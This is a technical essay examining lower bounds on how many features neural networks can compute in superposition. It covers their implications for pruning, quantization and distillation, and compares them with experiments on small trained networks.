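### One trained network is one function

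A trained network can have a much shorter description than its list of weights. The network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons has 10,000 weights. They built a substitute by giving each input a random set of five neurons, swapping connections to reduce the overlaps, and setting all the weights from just three numbers. Its loss was only about 1.12 times that of the trained network, so a short program, a random seed and three numbers are enough to describe nearly the same function. Counting bits therefore can't rule out a smaller network that computes this function, though this doesn't prove that one exists.

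Adler and Shavit anticipate this objection. They reply that modern architectures are designed to implement a vast family of functions, and that their bound applies to this expressivity before training. This is correct, and someone choosing a width before seeing the data can use the bound to rule out networks too small to compute most tasks in the family. But the bound doesn't show whether a smaller network could do the same job as one that is already trained.

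The bound applies to a single function if that function is typical of its family. If someone fixes the architecture and then draws a task at random, the network's parameters almost certainly need at least about the minimum number of bits. Some knowledge, such as which telephone number belongs to which person, resembles a random draw.

Later layers can adapt to the order of a hidden layer's outputs, so the data determine only which features the network needs. Specifying the features alone takes fewer bits than specifying their order too.

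### Training on shuffled text

Adler and Shavit also suggest how the bound might extend to language models. They expect an architecture trained on English to compute a very different function from the same architecture trained on Mandarin. They imagine shuffling all r words of a training text. If any two sufficiently different shuffles led to functions that differ on at least a fraction 2ε of their inputs, each shuffle would act as a separate task, and the architecture would need Ω(r log r) bits. They leave this question for future work.

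A proof would need three things:

1. A fixed set of test inputs, and a rule for deciding when two outputs count as different.
2. A way to handle the randomness in training, for example by using the same random seed for every shuffle. Otherwise, two runs on the same text could give different functions.
3. A very large set of shuffles, any two of which lead to functions that differ on more than a fraction 2ε of the tests. English and Mandarin give only two functions, and choosing between two functions takes one bit.

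The rate Ω(r log r) is too high for a fixed vocabulary. Swapping two copies of the same word leaves the text unchanged, so a text of r words from a vocabulary of V has at most V^r distinct orders. Specifying an order takes at most r log₂ V bits, which is O(r) when V is fixed. For a trillion words and a vocabulary of 100,000, this limit is 16.6 trillion bits, whereas log₂(r!) is 38.4 trillion.

There is also reason to doubt that different shuffles lead to very different functions. Shuffling removes almost everything a network could learn about the language except word frequencies, which are the same in every shuffle. A network that learned only these frequencies would compute the same function each time. The functions would differ widely only if the network memorised much of the order or training amplified accidental differences between the shuffles.

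A small network with 10 billion 16-bit parameters holds 160 billion bits, about a hundredth of the 16.6 trillion, so it has far too few settings to give every sufficiently different shuffle its own function. A proof would therefore have to use some property that such networks lack, and it wouldn't apply to a network with far fewer bits than its training text has words.

### Pruning, quantization and distillation

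Engineers mainly compress networks by pruning (removing weights), quantization (storing each weight in fewer bits), and distillation (training a smaller network to imitate a larger one). Adler and Shavit say in their abstract that the bound limits how far one can sparsify or distill a model while preserving its expressibility. In the introduction, they extend the limit to compression that doesn't sacrifice accuracy.

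The claim about expressibility follows from the theorem. Suppose a network with two layers of 2,000 neurons and 8-bit parameters could output a million features in any order. Its 8.004 million parameters would take up about 64 million bits, while the task needs only 18.49 million. A compressed version that still handles every order has to meet the following minimums.

| Compression method | Minimum that must remain |
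|---|---|
| Quantization, with all parameters kept | 2.31 bits per parameter on average |
| Pruning, with different positions for each task | About 20 per cent of the parameters |
| Pruning, with the same positions for every task | About 29 per cent of the parameters |
| Distillation into two narrower 8-bit layers | 1,075 neurons per layer |

Pruning can remove more weights when the positions of the kept weights can vary, because the choice of positions also carries information. All the methods remove bits from the same surplus, so pruning to the limit leaves nothing for quantization to remove. Even if the network is allowed to fail 10 per cent of the tests, quantization needs at least 2.06 bits per parameter. These minimums come from counting alone, so a method that meets them may still fail.

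The claim about accuracy doesn't follow for an individual network. For example, a cyclic shift of a million features takes only 20 bits to specify. Distillation also usually starts from one teacher, and the student may only have to imitate it on some of its inputs. To conclude that a trained network can't shrink below a certain size, we would have to show that its function is about as hard to describe as a random member of the family.

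### Does the number of parameters estimate the number of features?

Adler and Shavit also say that their work establishes the number of parameters as a good estimator of the number of features a network computes. For the tasks they study, the maximum number of features grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors. But the constants leave a very wide range for what that maximum is at a given number of parameters.

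For example, their construction for Neural Permutation needs a matrix with about 17 billion entries to guarantee that it can reorder a million features, even with the steeper ramp. At 8 bits per entry, the counting bound would allow that matrix to reorder about 4.4 billion features, more than 4,000 times as many.

A trained network could also fall below the lower figure, since it need not use its parameters efficiently. It could exceed the upper figure if its features don't have to be an arbitrary list. For example, a random layer makes every pairwise AND readable, even though its weights can be generated from a single seed.

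We would also have to decide what counts as a feature. Shi and colleagues give the example of a single neuron that holds the difference between two sparse yes-or-no features. A readout with a ReLU recovers both unless they are on together, but the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance. The neuron therefore holds two usable features or none, depending on the readout and the accuracy required. They also distinguish features that a probe can read from features that affect the network's behaviour, since a probe may find a feature that no later layer uses.

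Interpretability researchers at Anthropic identified about twelve million features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and thought it quite likely that the full number was orders of magnitude higher. By the counting bound, two 8-bit layers need at least about 4,070 neurons each to output twelve million features in any order, and at least about 46,400 each to output a hundred times as many. But the feature count doesn't test the bound, because the researchers counted features that the model's activations represent, and a layer can represent features without having computed them.

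### Which assumptions matter?

The bound on bits requires fewer assumptions than the comparisons with real networks do.

The bound is for features that are either 0 or 1, but real features often vary in strength. A network that multiplies two such features, or outputs the smaller of the two, also computes their AND whenever both values are 0 or 1. The bound therefore still applies if the network has to be correct on inputs made of zeros and ones. Handling the values in between may take more neurons than the bound indicates.

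The constructions need the assumption that few features are active at once. The lower bound doesn't, but its tests for 2-AND turn on exactly two features and leave all the others off. Ordinary text probably activates many features at once, so a language model may never receive such an input, in which case mistakes on it would do no harm. To apply the bound to a trained model, we would need a similar set of tests among the inputs the model receives.

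The bound assumes that the outputs come in a fixed order. Without one, the minimum can be much lower, and for the universal AND it falls to zero. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their results may overstate the constraints on tasks whose outputs can come in any order.

The step from bits to neurons assumes that each parameter has bounded precision, although the bound on bits does not. This assumption is reasonable for real networks, because computers store each parameter in a fixed number of bits. The blog post *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* gives an example of what unlimited precision would allow. The task is to recognise correct pairs of first and last names. Each first name gets a different number as its score, and the matching last name gets the negative of that number. The scores of a correct pair add up to 0, while any other pair makes one of two ReLU neurons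 positive. Two neurons can therefore recognise any number of pairs, as long as no name appears in more than one. With 8-bit scores, however, they can recognise at most 256 pairs, because each pair needs a different value.

In the post's six-neuron network, trained on eight such pairs, some neurons used these cancelling scores and others shared the pairs in superposition. Even a small trained network can mix methods, which makes it harder to infer its capacity from its number of neurons.

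### How close does training get to the limit?

To show that a trained network is near the limit, we have to compare the bits its task requires with the bits its parameters hold. Showing that it uses superposition isn't enough.

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit studied small networks trained with gradient descent to compute Boolean formulas. They looked for codes, which are patterns of positive and negative weights that several neurons share for the inputs of one feature. They could read these codes from the weight matrices without running the network. They wanted to relate the number of parameters to capacity, meaning the set of features that the network can compute with low error.

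According to the description of that work in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a fixed number of neurons can hold only a limited number of reliable codes, and adding more features makes the codes overlap and causes errors. Performance during training improved closely in step with the appearance of the codes. This supports the idea that trained networks use output channels, but a network can use them and still be far from the limit.

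### More neurons with the same number of parameters

Kong and colleagues tested whether the number of neurons matters when the number of non-zero parameters is fixed. In one experiment, a network with eight hidden neurons had to decide whether any of eight clauses was true. Each clause was the AND of four variables, and no variable appeared twice. They then replaced each neuron with two and divided the original neuron's inputs between them. This duplicated the outgoing weights, so they removed the smallest weights to restore the original number of non-zero parameters. They then continued training both the original network and the split one.

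| Network | Accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|
| Original, 8 neurons | 78.7% |
| 16 neurons, inputs divided at random | 88.7% |
| 16 neurons, each clause kept together | 99.4% |

A lack of parameter bits can't explain the original network's errors. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to divide 32 variables into eight unordered groups of four, so specifying the formula takes 66 bits. The original network has 273 parameters, which hold about 2,200 bits even at 8 bits each. Eight neurons are also enough, since each could compute one clause exactly, but training didn't find this solution.

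Dividing the inputs makes a good solution easier to find because it reduces interference. Two clauses can interfere in a neuron only if all eight of their variables connect to it. With a random division into two halves, this happens in about one neuron in 256. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of neurons where two clauses can interfere falls by a factor of about 128.

Keeping each clause together also gives the network information, through the pattern of connections, about which variables may belong together, so the 99.4 per cent result doesn't come from the additional neurons alone. The random division provides no such information, so its gain of 10 percentage points is better evidence for the effect of reducing interference. Adding neurons wasn't enough by itself either, since the results were generally worse when Kong and colleagues let the new neurons share inputs,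 with the same number of neurons and non-zero parameters.

Dividing neurons also improved image classification, in some cases doubling accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories. A classifier with 32 neurons, each divided into four, matched an ordinary classifier with 1.2 times as many non-zero parameters. The gains shrank as the original network became wider, but they shrank less when the number of categories grew with it. In the Boolean experiments with eight original neurons, the gains levelled off beyond about 16 clauses.

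In the *Circuits in Superposition* construction from Apollo Research, the number of parameters, rather than the number of neurons, limits how many small networks fit into a large one, but this describes what carefully chosen weights can do. Experiments by Kong and colleagues show that parameter count is not all that matters when small networks are trained, since the arrangement of the same number of parameters can strongly affect what training achieves.

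### What do networks learn for the universal AND?

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, with three inputs on at a time. A layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons had to support all 4,950 ANDs, and a second, linear layer read them out.

Each neuron in the trained networks had a substantial weight from every input, unlike in the design where each neuron connects to a small random subset of the inputs. Each weight was close to one of two values, such as 0.1 and −0.25, so for any two inputs x and y, the neurons fall into four groups. The following table uses a bias of 0.05 and ignores the other inputs.

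| Weights from x and y | Neither on | Only x on | Only y on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To compute x ∧ y, the readout adds the first and last rows, subtracts the two middle ones and multiplies the result by four. This gives 0, 0, 0 and 1. The other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons in each group.

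Newgas estimates that the variance of this noise grows as v²/n for v active inputs and n neurons. The network therefore needs four times as many neurons to keep the variance constant when the number of active inputs doubles. With about ten or more active inputs, some networks did not compute ANDs, especially those with no more neurons than inputs. One solution they learned instead was to output about 0.4(x + y), which requires no ReLUs.

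The networks still shared neurons between ANDs when they had 4,950 neurons, enough to give each AND its own. This suggests that training doesn't necessarily minimise the number of neurons each AND uses. It may spread each computation over all available neurons because this reduces the error.

These networks can't show how closely training approaches the lower bound, which is 0 bits for this fixed task. Newgas also gave the 1,000-neuron network's readout 10 million weights, and says the model has too many parameters to approach the theoretical limits.

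### One hundred functions in 50 neurons

The number of functions a trained network computes can also depend on how training measures errors. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network that seemed to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs with only 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this result to an unintended term that mixed other inputs into the target outputs. Without that term, training on squared errors gave a loss no better than computing 50 functions perfectly and ignoring the other 50.

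Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also used clean targets but raised the errors to higher powers. With squared errors, the network again learned only half the functions. With each higher power they tried, from 2.5 to 8, it learned all 100 about equally well. When errors were raised to the fourth power, the solution that ignores half the functions had about 28 times the loss of the trained network. However, when one input was on, its output was only about 81 per cent of the correct value, because smaller outputs also reduce interference with the inactive outputs.

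The network thus computed two functions per neuron. A larger version with 1,000 functions and 500 neurons also spread its errors fairly evenly, but at the same ratio, so this doesn't show whether capacity grows faster than width. These networks were also far from the limit on how many bits their weights can store. Specifying the order of the 100 outputs would take 525 bits even if any order were possible, while 10,000 weights hold 80,000 bits at 8 bits each.

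### Measurements of bits and width

Memorisation allows a more direct comparison with the counting argument, because the experimenter knows exactly how many random bits the network has to learn. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes a small network trained to reproduce a random table of bits. The network learned about 2 bits per parameter over a reasonable range of sizes, while the report's best hand-built design reached 1.58.

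If trained networks could use only 2 bits per parameter for other tasks too, two layers that can output a million features in any order would need at least 2,150 neurons each, instead of 1,075 at 8 bits per parameter. But memorising a table is a different task from reordering features, so the 2-bit figure may not apply.

*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) measures how memory grows with width. In its experiments, a network of width N had to associate random N-bit input patterns with random N-bit output patterns. The number of associations it could learn grew in proportion to N, and the slope increased with depth.

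Each association contains N output bits, so learning a number of associations proportional to N means learning on the order of N² bits. The information learned therefore grows at the same rate as the number of weights, even though the number of associations grows more slowly than the n²/log n features in Adler and Shavit's bound. This supports the link between parameters and information, although the network used a special learning algorithm and had to recall patterns rather than compute new features.

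The available measurements of language models mostly concern loss. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that experiments support a theory in which superposition makes the loss fall in inverse proportion to width. Doubling the width would then halve the part of the loss that comes from storing features in too few dimensions. This theory describes how well a model represents its features, not how many new ones a wider layer can compute.
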